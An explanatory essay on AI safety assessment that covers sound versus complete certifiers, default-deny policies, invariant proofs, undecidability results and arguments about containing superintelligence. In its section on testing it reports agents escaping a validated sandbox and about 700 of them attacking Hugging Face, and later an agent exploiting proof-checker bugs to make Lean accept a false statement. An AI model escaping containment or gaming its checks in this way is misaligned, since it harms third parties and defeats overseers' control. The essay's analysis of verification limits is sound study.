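# Can safety assessment reliably reject unsafe AI systems while certifying only a restricted class of safe ones?

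## Rejecting, certifying and leaving undecided

A safety assessment is a judgement about whether a system is safe enough to use. Aviation authorities assess aircraft, drug regulators assess medicines, and AI developers and government institutes now assess AI models. The assessor, which can be a person, an organisation or a computer program, needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe. An example is "this program never writes outside its own memory". The statement "this chatbot is harmless" would need a definition of harm before it could serve as a specification.

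An assessor can make a mistake by approving an unsafe system or by rejecting a safe one. When accidents could do great harm, approving an unsafe system is usually the worse mistake, so assessors could aim never to approve one and accept that they will reject some safe systems. Whether this is possible for AI depends on a few ideas from logic and computer science.

### Three verdicts

An assessor that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time will sometimes have to guess, so it helps to allow a third answer, "undecided". The assessor certifies a system by declaring, on stated grounds, that it meets the specification. It refutes a system by showing that it is unsafe with a counterexample, which is a specific input or run on which the system breaks the specification. A system that has been neither certified nor refuted is undecided. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement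 and autonomous AI, starts from the halting problem, the result that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will stop. It derives that no procedure can give a correct yes-or-no safety verdict on every system. This theorem does not apply to procedures that may leave some systems undecided.

Some software verifiers already certify programs, reject them or leave them undecided. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests these verifiers, which are programs that check whether other programs satisfy a given property. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* allows the answers True, False and Unknown, and Unknown includes crashes and running out of time or memory. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks with C programs and gave a verifier 15 minutes of processor time for each (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). A correct proof earned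 2 points and a correctly found violation earned 1, while a false alarm lost 16 points and a wrong proof lost 32. With those scores, answering True raises a verifier's score on average only if the answer is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. Below that, the verifier does better to answer Unknown, which scores zero.

An assessor is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. The systems it certifies are its certified class. If S is the set of safe systems and C the certified class, soundness means that C lies inside S, and completeness means that S lies inside C. Coverage is the share of S that falls inside C. (A share only makes sense for a finite collection, or with some weighting of the systems. Among all possible programs there are infinitely many safe ones and infinitely many unsafe ones.)

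Most sound assessors are incomplete, often by design. Monniaux (2022) points out in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* that designers of static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, often give up completeness from the start. His example is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value that each variable can take. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10, copies it into y, and fails only if x − y is not zero. The program is safe, but interval arithmetic records only that x and y each lie between 0 and 10, not that they are equal. It can therefore conclude only that x − y lies between −10 and 10, which leaves the program undecided.

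Makers of bug-finding tools use "sound" and "complete" the other way round, which can confuse anyone who reads further. In the coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a tool is sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no violations. The abstract of a talk at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, describes the same difference in usage between people who analyse running programs and people who analyse code. "Sound" always seems to mean that a tool's results are true, but the kind of result differs. A tool that reports bugs is sound if it raises no false alarms, while a tool that certifies systems as safe is sound if it certifies no unsafe system.

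### Two ways to reject reliably

An assessor rejects a system by refusing to approve it, and can do so without refuting anything. "Reliably rejecting unsafe systems" can therefore mean either never approving an unsafe system or finding a counterexample for every unsafe system, which is complete refutation. Never approving an unsafe system requires soundness and default-deny, the rule that nobody may run or release a system until the assessor has certified it. Complete refutation requires much more, since an assessor under default-deny need not know what is wrong with the systems it rejects, or whether anything is.

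The two skills come apart in practice. SV-COMP now publishes one ranking that counts only True answers and another that counts only False answers. CPAchecker, a verifier that does both, scored 20,589 for proofs and 7,389 for violations in 2026. Goblint scored 22,673 for proofs and did not enter the ranking for violations at all. (A good score is still weaker than soundness, by the way. A single wrong proof makes an assessor unsound, while in the competition it costs 32 points.)

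An assessor can avoid approving any unsafe system by rejecting everything. Similarly, the newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. It is harder to reject unsafe systems while certifying a large class of safe ones, including some that people want to use.

A hypothetical assessor receives 1,000 systems, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. It certifies 540 of the safe ones, refutes 70 of the unsafe ones, and leaves 390 undecided. Under default-allow, the opposite of default-deny, every system may run unless the assessor has refuted it.

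| Verdict | Safe | Unsafe | Under default-deny | Under default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 540 | 0 | approve | approve |
| Refuted | 0 | 70 | reject | reject |
| Undecided | 360 | 30 | reject | approve |

This assessor is sound because none of the 540 systems it certifies is unsafe. It certifies 540 of the 900 safe systems, so its coverage is 60 per cent. Default-deny approves only those 540. It keeps out all 100 unsafe systems, including the 30 in which nobody found a fault, but it also keeps out 360 safe ones. Default-allow also approves the 390 undecided systems, for a total of 930. These include all 900 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, so about one in 31 approved systems is unsafe. Which default to adopt is a policy question, and it is harder to answer because the assessor can't tell how many of the 390 undecided systems are safe.

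Which improvements in assessment help depends on the default. Suppose the assessor gets better at finding faults and refutes 90 unsafe systems instead of 70. Under default-allow, the number of unsafe systems in use drops from 30 to 10. Under default-deny, the list of approved systems does not change, although the developers of 20 more systems now know what to fix. Suppose instead that the assessor gets better at proving safety and certifies 260 more safe systems, for a total of 800. Those 260 systems go into use under default-deny, while nothing changes under default-allow. So a laboratory or regulator that says it will release only what it can show to be safe gets little direct help from more bug-hunting, and needs proofs or whatever it accepts in their place.

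### Refuting a "never" and proving one

Many specifications are statements that something bad never happens. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called such a statement a safety property and contrasted it with a liveness property, which requires that something must happen, such as a program finishing. This meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one in some ways and wider in others. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property of a queue, though a failure may hurt nobody.

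*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the idea exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy P. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies P. A finite recording can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. For example, a recording of a customer waiting an hour can't refute the claim that every customer eventually gets an answer, because the answer may still come. Most real requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

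Logicians have a notation for the difference between refuting a "never" and proving it, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply it to AI security. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, running on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. Anyone can check a single case by running the program for s steps and looking. The two statements of interest are then:

- P is unsafe: there is an x and there is an s such that Viol(P, x, s).
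- P is safe: for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

A Sigma-1 (Σ1) statement has the form "there is a case", and a Pi-1 (Π1) statement has the form "for all cases", where a program can check each case in finite time. One case is enough to prove a Sigma-1 statement, and for "P is unsafe" that case is the counterexample. A passed test proves only one instance of a Pi-1 statement and leaves the others unproven.

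An assessor that tries every input for every number of steps will eventually find any violation that exists, so it can reject every unsafe program. On a safe program, the search never ends. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive when it sounds but proves nothing when it is silent. If the assessor stops the search early, having found no violation does not show that the program is safe. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) notes that no bug finder can both catch every bug and always stop, since it would solve the halting problem.

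The best-known version of the point about testing comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. His *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, roughly 18 million billion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing this one circuit on every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

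The claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Every real computer is also finite, but a machine with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states, and Kang and Kim argue that for billions of bits this is no different in practice from infinity. Tests can prove that something never happens only if they are known to cover every case, which is almost never true for systems of any substantial size.

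Kang and Kim's own example comes from AI. In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents built on an unreleased model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped by chaining together vulnerabilities that no test had covered, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape was a counterexample to the Pi-1 statement "Nothing escapes from this sandbox", which had held in every earlier test.

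### How a finite proof covers infinitely many runs

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the system's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For safety properties, the usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property of the system's state that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the bad event. If all three conditions are met, the bad event never happens, however long the system runs.

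Lamport's example was a buffer between two processes, a producer that adds messages and a consumer that removes them. The buffer holds a fixed number of messages, say ten. The producer must never add to a full buffer, and the consumer must never take from an empty one. In a simplified version, the producer checks for room in one step and adds a message in the next, while the consumer checks for a message and then removes it. The two processes' steps can interleave in any order, forever, so there are infinitely many possible runs.

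The natural candidate for an invariant is that n, the number of messages in the buffer, is between 0 and 10. It holds at the start, when the buffer is empty, and it rules out the bad events, but it fails the condition about steps. Suppose the buffer holds ten messages and the producer has just passed its check. That state satisfies the candidate, and the next step takes n to 11. The program never reaches this state, but the candidate doesn't exclude it, so the proof fails.

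The repair is to claim more. Add to the candidate that n is below 10 whenever the producer has passed its check and not yet added its message, and that n is above 0 whenever the consumer has passed its check and not yet removed one. Then there are four kinds of step to look at:

- The producer passes its check only when n is below 10, which is what the invariant demands.
- The producer adds a message only after passing its check, so n ends at 10 at most. A larger n cannot upset the consumer.
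- The consumer passes its check only when n is above 0.
- The consumer removes a message only after passing its check, so n ends at 0 at least. A smaller n only makes more room for the producer.

Four short checks establish that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of steps in any order.

The program was safe even though the first attempt to prove it failed. An assessor that tried only "n is between 0 and 10" would have left the program undecided, and a default-deny rule would have blocked it. Much lost coverage probably comes from safe systems for which the assessor has not found the argument that shows they are safe.

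Even a completed proof depends on four conditions outside it, according to Kang and Kim: the program that checks the proof must be sound, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the specification must capture what people meant by safe, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. Some of these fail in practice. Version 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three soundness bugs, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to develop two ways of making Lean accept a false statement. In the July sandbox failure, the model did not match the system. The testers treated the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, as a channel for fetching software, but the registry OpenAI deployed could also send its own requests. The agents would still have got out even if there had been a valid proof about the sandbox as the testers pictured it.

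## Judging programs from their code: what undecidability rules out

The buffer program was already safe, and proving it took only a stronger invariant. But no assessor, however patient and ingenious, can find such a proof for every safe program. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. In November 2026 Pérez-Acle worked out what this means for a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, which of an AI assistant's programs may run.

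The setting favours the gatekeeper. It knows the rules exactly, it can read the code, and it can simulate a program for as long as it likes. In return, it has to deal with a language that can express any computation, and with programs that may run forever and use any amount of memory. It must also back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a mechanical check can verify in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules, each as a separate problem:

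- The program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- What the program publishes does not depend on a secret.
- The program eventually answers every request.

### Solve a puzzle, then do the forbidden thing

A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. A set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member. That procedure may run forever on a non-member.

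The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. It is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. G runs forever if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever". When G is given its own text, D's answer about G is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct.

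If a program halts, an assessor can still confirm this by running it and waiting. No procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one existed, the assessor could alternate steps of the two procedures until one of them answered. That would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The other results come from building programs whose safety depends on a question of this kind. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first simulates M on w internally and then performs the forbidden operation. The new program is unsafe if M stops on w and safe if M runs forever, because it then never reaches the forbidden operation. A procedure that confirmed every safe program could therefore be used to confirm every case in which a program runs forever, which no procedure can do.

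An unsafe program can be confirmed as unsafe, and the certificate is the number of steps after which the violation occurs. For this rule, a gatekeeper can therefore list exactly the programs to refuse, with every unsafe program eventually appearing on the list, but it cannot list exactly the programs to allow.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states with its limits in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Rice's theorem applies to properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, which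 is easy to decide by counting. Nor does it directly cover what a program does while running, such as escaping from a sandbox before it gives its output. Kang and Kim therefore use the halting problem rather than Rice's theorem for their result about escapes.

### Secrets and answers are harder

For the rule about secrets, Pérez-Acle gives the program a secret bit, 0 or 1, and compares everything the program publishes in the two cases. An observer sees what the program publishes and in what order, but not when, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped. The same trick with a puzzle program M now works in both directions.

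| Rule | Program built from M | If M stops | If M runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden operation | Simulates M, then performs the operation | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Secret | Simulates M, then publishes the secret bit | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Secret | If the bit is 0, publishes 0 at once; if it is 1, publishes 0 only after M stops | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
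| Answers | On request n, simulates M for n steps and answers unless M has stopped by then | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Answers | Answers a request only after M stops | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |

The last column matters most because no one can confirm in general that M runs forever. For the forbidden operation, only "keeps the rule" appears there, so no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. For secrets and answers, both verdicts appear, so a gatekeeper can't have an exact list of what to allow or of what to refuse. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would decide the first rule but not the other two.

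One condition underlies all of this. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is on one side of a rule about visible behaviour exactly when there is a mechanical way to list finite records of observed events that define that side. A program must be on that side if and only if its behaviour begins with one of the listed records. "Performed the forbidden operation" meets this condition, since nothing the program does later can undo it. "Has never performed it" does not, because the program might perform it at the next step. "Answers every request" also fails, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

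Under any rule, a program that never does anything visible either complies or violates. A gatekeeper can't confirm every program in the same category, because one that has been silent so far may still act. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements so that a program complies by doing something. A gatekeeper can confirm "calls the audit function on input 0" by watching for the call, but it has no comparable way to confirm "never deletes a file".

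### A program that waits for a counterexample to Goldbach

The safety of even a short program can depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. One such program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that conjecture has been open since 1742.

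Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test that anyone is likely to run. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did nothing. A control program that waited for a square number of at least one million performed the forbidden operation at step 1,001, so the test can detect the operation, but only if it occurs within the steps that are run.

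An open problem may later be solved. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture in September. The weaker form replaces the two primes with two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2). With this proof, a program that waits for a counterexample to the weaker form can now be certified.

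The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, provides another example. Mathematicians had long known inequalities that hold for every whole number if and only if the hypothesis is true, and a program could wait for one of these to fail. Nobody could have certified that program until November 2026, when the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof checker Lean endorsed the result, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Undecidability means that no single procedure will eventually certify every such program, but it never ruled out a proof for this particular one.

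A theorem used as a safety certificate can be correctly proved yet fail to state the property that matters. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target, it requires their sum minus the target to be zero, with negative results counted as zero. This means 3 + 3 counts as a match for 20, and the pair (3, 3) works for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six checks that Karazoupis ran. It was valid, but it proved a different statement from Goldbach's conjecture. A gatekeeper that accepted it for the Goldbach program would be approving a program whose safety nobody has established.

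### The safe program that a given certifier must miss

Open problems show that some safe programs are currently hard to certify. Pérez-Acle also gives a method that takes any sound certifier and produces a safe program the certifier will never certify.

The program q goes through all possible certificates one by one, using the certifier V to check whether any of them certifies q itself. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. (A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program in any general-purpose language can refer to its own text.) If V accepted a certificate for q, q would eventually find it and perform the forbidden operation, so V would have certified an unsafe program. Because V is sound, it accepts no certificate for q. The search therefore runs forever without q performing the forbidden operation, so q is a safe program that V fails to certify.

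The program q consists of a copy of the certifier V and some added code, which stays about the same length however large V is. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound certifiers, including one that accepted any program whose text didn't contain the forbidden operation. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the added code was 938 to 949 characters. None of the four certified its own q, and no q acted within 100,000 steps.

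Anyone who knows that V is sound can see that q is safe and add it to the approved list. The enlarged certifier is still sound, but there is another safe program that it misses. If a sound certifier missed only finitely many safe programs, adding them all by hand would produce a sound certifier that confirms every safe program, which is impossible. So every sound certifier misses infinitely many. This doesn't determine what share it misses, and coverage could still be high for the programs that people write.

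### A time limit makes the question decidable but not quick

Real systems limit how long a program may run. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, limits the amount of computation in each transaction. Suppose each rule covers only the first T steps. The question is then decidable for all three rules, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. For the rule about answers, the number of requests must also be fixed.

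No checker can always tell from a program's code, faster than by running it, whether the program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. For any checker, we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text with the limit T and then does the opposite of the verdict. It performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and stops without performing it if the verdict is "forbidden". If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, give or take the overhead of running one program inside another.

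The program's text hardly grows as T increases, because T appears in it only as a number. Adding a digit to T makes the program one character longer, but the checker then takes about ten times as long.

Pérez-Acle tried this against eight gatekeepers with eight step limits T, from 8 to 1,024. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full T steps was right every time. The other seven each used a different rule: simulating the program for half of T, simulating it for the square root of T, scanning the text for the forbidden operation, always permitting, always forbidding, tossing a coin, or judging by the program's length. Each of these seven was wrong about its own adversary at every limit.

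This also answers the objection that the halting problem doesn't matter because real computers are finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. If it hasn't performed the forbidden operation by then, it never will. Safety on such a machine can therefore be decided by running the program for 2ᵐ steps, but with just 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. No always-correct checker can do fundamentally better in the worst case, by the argument above, and Pérez-Acle shows that the checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges.

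Running a program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden operation takes about T steps. A check that reads the code in advance can be faster than this on every program only if it sometimes errs or abstains. A sound check that is fast on every program must therefore leave some safe programs undecided.

### A list that is good enough

None of this troubles a gatekeeper that is willing to turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it is obliged to admit from those it is merely permitted to admit. Write O for the first set, P for all the programs that keep the rule, and A for those the gatekeeper actually admits. It does its job if

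O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

that is, if A contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In the terms used so far, A is the certified class, A ⊆ P is soundness, and O ⊆ A is a promise about coverage that stops short of completeness.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can keep both promises exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. Such a gatekeeper decides the set it admits, and conversely, any procedure that decides A can serve as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting indefinitely, A only needs to be confirmable.

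If the gatekeeper has to admit every permitted program, then O and P are the same. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider described that case in 2006, as Pérez-Acle recounts. They showed that the policies an analysis can enforce by accepting or rejecting programs before they run are exactly the decidable ones. They also considered monitors, which watch a program as it runs and step in. A monitor can enforce at most the policies whose violations are confirmable. It can enforce the ban on a forbidden operation, which no advance check can do without rejecting some safe programs. But Kang and Kim point out that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. Somebody still has to show that the program has no way around the monitor. If the possible ways around it are few and known, they can be checked one by one. Otherwise, showing that there are none means proving another claim about every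 possible case.

A very small example of a good list is the set of all two-instruction programs that load a number and then return it. You can tell from a program's text whether it has this form, and every such program keeps all three rules. Nobody would want to use only these programs, but the list shows that undecidability doesn't prevent a guarantee about a restricted class. The check that the Linux kernel runs on small programs called eBPF programs defines a working list of this type, with far more useful programs on it. Proof-carrying code is another version. The developer finds a proof for each program and supplies it with the code, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

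Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a crude list leaves out, using machines small enough that exact answers are available. One list admitted only machines that contained no forbidden operation. It covered 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For secrets, a list of machines that never publish anything covered 35.3 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five. Neither list admitted an unsafe machine. Both left out safe machines because the lists were crude, since a better method could have decided every case.

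Making some admissions optional doesn't always help either. Suppose each program arrives tagged "mandatory" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program tagged "mandatory". Infinitely many safe programs are now optional, but the mandatory ones still include a copy of every safe program, so no list can meet the requirement. A developer or regulator who wants a guarantee has to limit which programs it promises to admit.

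### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems are about the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause trouble. The experiment tested 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple machine with a few registers and instructions such as "add one" and "jump". Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe.

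A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions. The share it missed rose with program length, reaching 30.2 per cent at 24 instructions. Few programs were unsafe, so these misses made up only about one in 200 of all programs of that length. A 16-step test missed at most 2.9 per cent of the unsafe programs, and a 32-step test at most 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

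Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on an even smaller machine. Every unsafe one performed the forbidden operation within six steps. Sound methods, which gave a verdict only on proper evidence, certified 98.2 per cent of the programs for safety and were never wrong.

Random programs that misbehave nearly always do so early, but a program designed to defeat a particular gatekeeper is certain to succeed. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". The tendency of random programs to misbehave early doesn't make any fixed test safe, since anyone can write a program that counts to a million before misbehaving.

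The experiment left out programs that none of the labelling methods could settle, and those are probably the most likely to misbehave late. More importantly, nobody writes software by picking instructions at random, and Pérez-Acle says the figures are not an estimate for deployed AI agents. An AI system's programs could resemble the random ones in this respect if nothing pushes the system to beat the check. If the system gains something by getting past the check, as the agents in the July sandbox did by getting out, the hostile programs are the better comparison.

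The experiment's results for secrets were also different. Longer tests missed no leaks, but they still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on the test's length. Pérez-Acle traced the rejections at 1,024 and 4,096 steps to a single cause. Each of those programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but faster for one than for the other. Whenever the test stopped, the program had published more of the sequence for one value, and this difference looked like a leak.

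### Containing a superintelligence

The construction with the puzzle and the forbidden operation comes from an earlier argument about AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) considered a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They defined containment as a control procedure that stops the AI from acting if its program, given the state of the world as input, would harm people, and otherwise lets it act. They described a program that runs any given computation and then harms people. Predicting whether this program will do harm requires solving the halting problem, so no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Because they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, they concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

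The proof is correct, but the definition requires the control procedure to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one, so the procedure must be both sound and complete. The paper concludes that, in practice, people must live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true only if wrongly blocking a harmless machine counts as an error. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that never allows harm because it lets the machine act only when it has a proof of harmlessness, though such a procedure may block the machine most of the time.

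Alfonseca and colleagues discuss restricted classes of programs but reject them. They argue that the AI that people want for problems such as epidemics and climate change has to be written in a fully general language and take the whole state of the world as input. They may be right, but this is a claim about which machines are useful, and no theorem in the paper supports it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, but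 its designers could build it not to.

The first half of the reply doesn't quite settle the matter. The proof uses one fixed program and varies only the input, so even for a single known machine there may be no procedure that tells the harmful inputs from the harmless ones. The second half is therefore more important, since it says the machine need not be of this kind. AI agents that write and run their own code do seem to be of this kind, unless something like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper comes between writing the code and running it. CSER also concedes that a complex AI system could be unpredictable in practice even if logic doesn't require it to be.

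The theorem does not apply to real machines, because its proof requires unlimited memory and theirs is finite. But predicting what a real machine will do may take as much computation as running it through all its states, so finite memory helps much less than building a machine that is easier to analyse.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for a broader theorem, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. When inputs are unlimited, the obstacle is Rice's theorem together with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

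Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, though the search can be hopelessly long. But no single procedure can decide safety for all finite systems. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no procedure can list exactly the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof turns each program into a sentence describing a completed run of that program. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if the program stops. Since the structure can be any finite size, deciding whether one exists would solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result to argue against Melo and colleagues' proposal to restrict AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to stop.

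Undecidability is a good objection to the claim that one procedure can judge every system of every size, but one proof can still cover every size of one design. In the buffer program, for example, we can replace 10 with any capacity k in the invariant, and the same four checks prove the program safe for every k.

The paper then describes self-modification as a rule that turns one version of a program into the next. Its theorem is that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute.

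That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies only to modification rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and designers can choose other rules. Suppose safe means "every output is an even number", the first version always outputs 0, and each new version adds 2 to the old output. No two versions compute the same function, but a one-line proof shows that they are all safe. Restricting the modification rule is one of the remedies in the paper's discussion of practice. Another is for the system to stop after each change and wait for somebody to certify the new version, which is default-deny for updates. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though an assessor may be unable to certify many of the updates that developers want.

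### Testing a system and reading it

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers systems closer to today's neural networks. It claims that there are two independent barriers to certifying that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended on every input.

The first result, a computational one, is that the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem for networks that can simulate any program. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not general enough for the theorem to apply, because they have a limited context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision. For these models, the paper relies instead on a result about ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. Checking properties of these networks is NP-hard, so no method is fast on all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finite hardware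 therefore helps only partly, since it makes checking possible in principle but the check may take too long to be practical. Like the others, this result is about methods that must work for all networks, and a particular network may be easy to check.

The second barrier is that a finite number of tests may not distinguish an aligned system from an unaligned one. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same output unless x falls between the two thresholds. A verifier that tries finitely many inputs may never test one in that range. If it then certifies both systems, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete. After n tests, there is always an untested interval at least 1/(n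 + 1) wide, and the thresholds of aligned systems that a sound verifier must reject can fill half of it.

This argument is sound for verifiers that only test a system from the outside, but not for all verifiers, because one that can read the system can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. The paper's definition gives the verifier the system, including its parameters, but the proof assumes it can only try inputs. In Agarwal's experiment, a method that carries intervals through a small network, much as interval arithmetic carries them through a program, certified up to 49 per cent of the region that was supposed to be safe. That region contains infinitely many inputs, which the method didn't have to test one at a time.

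Agarwal concludes that an assessor can have any two of soundness, completeness and reasonable speed, but not all three. For ReLU networks, this follows from the first barrier alone if P ≠ NP. An assessor that certifies only a restricted class of safe systems gives up completeness to keep soundness and speed.

### A limit on complicated cases

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification is limited even for single decisions. An instance consists of an input, the system's output and a policy, encoded together as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million zeros have much lower complexity than a million random bits. According to Hasan, any fixed sound verifier has a complexity threshold above which it can't certify every compliant instance.

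The theorem concerns proofs that an instance both complies with the policy and has complexity above n. Suppose a verifier could prove this for arbitrarily large n. Then a short program could go through all the proofs, stop at the first one for a given n, and print the instance it is about. That program is only a little longer than the number n written out, so when n is large, the instance's complexity is below n, which contradicts the proof. So no such proofs exist for large n.

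But the trouble comes entirely from the second half of the statement, the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain bound, and this remains true if the statement also says that the string complies with a policy. A verifier that only wants to establish compliance doesn't need to prove anything about complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed must not exceed 50, the input is a camera image full of random noise, and the output is 42. The noise can make the instance arbitrarily complex, but checking that 42 is at most 50 still proves that it complies. If a computation that always finishes can check a policy, every compliant instance has a proof, however complex the instance is.

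As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it can't get around the claimed limit, because if the verifier's formal system contained no proof for some instance, it would have nothing to check.

### When a better search finds nothing

All the results so far limit what the assessor can do. Kang and Kim prove that an AI model's failure to find a fault can't be trusted as a general test of safety, even if the model was trained on every known exploit. Such a model would still be much better at finding faults than an assessor that tries inputs in order.

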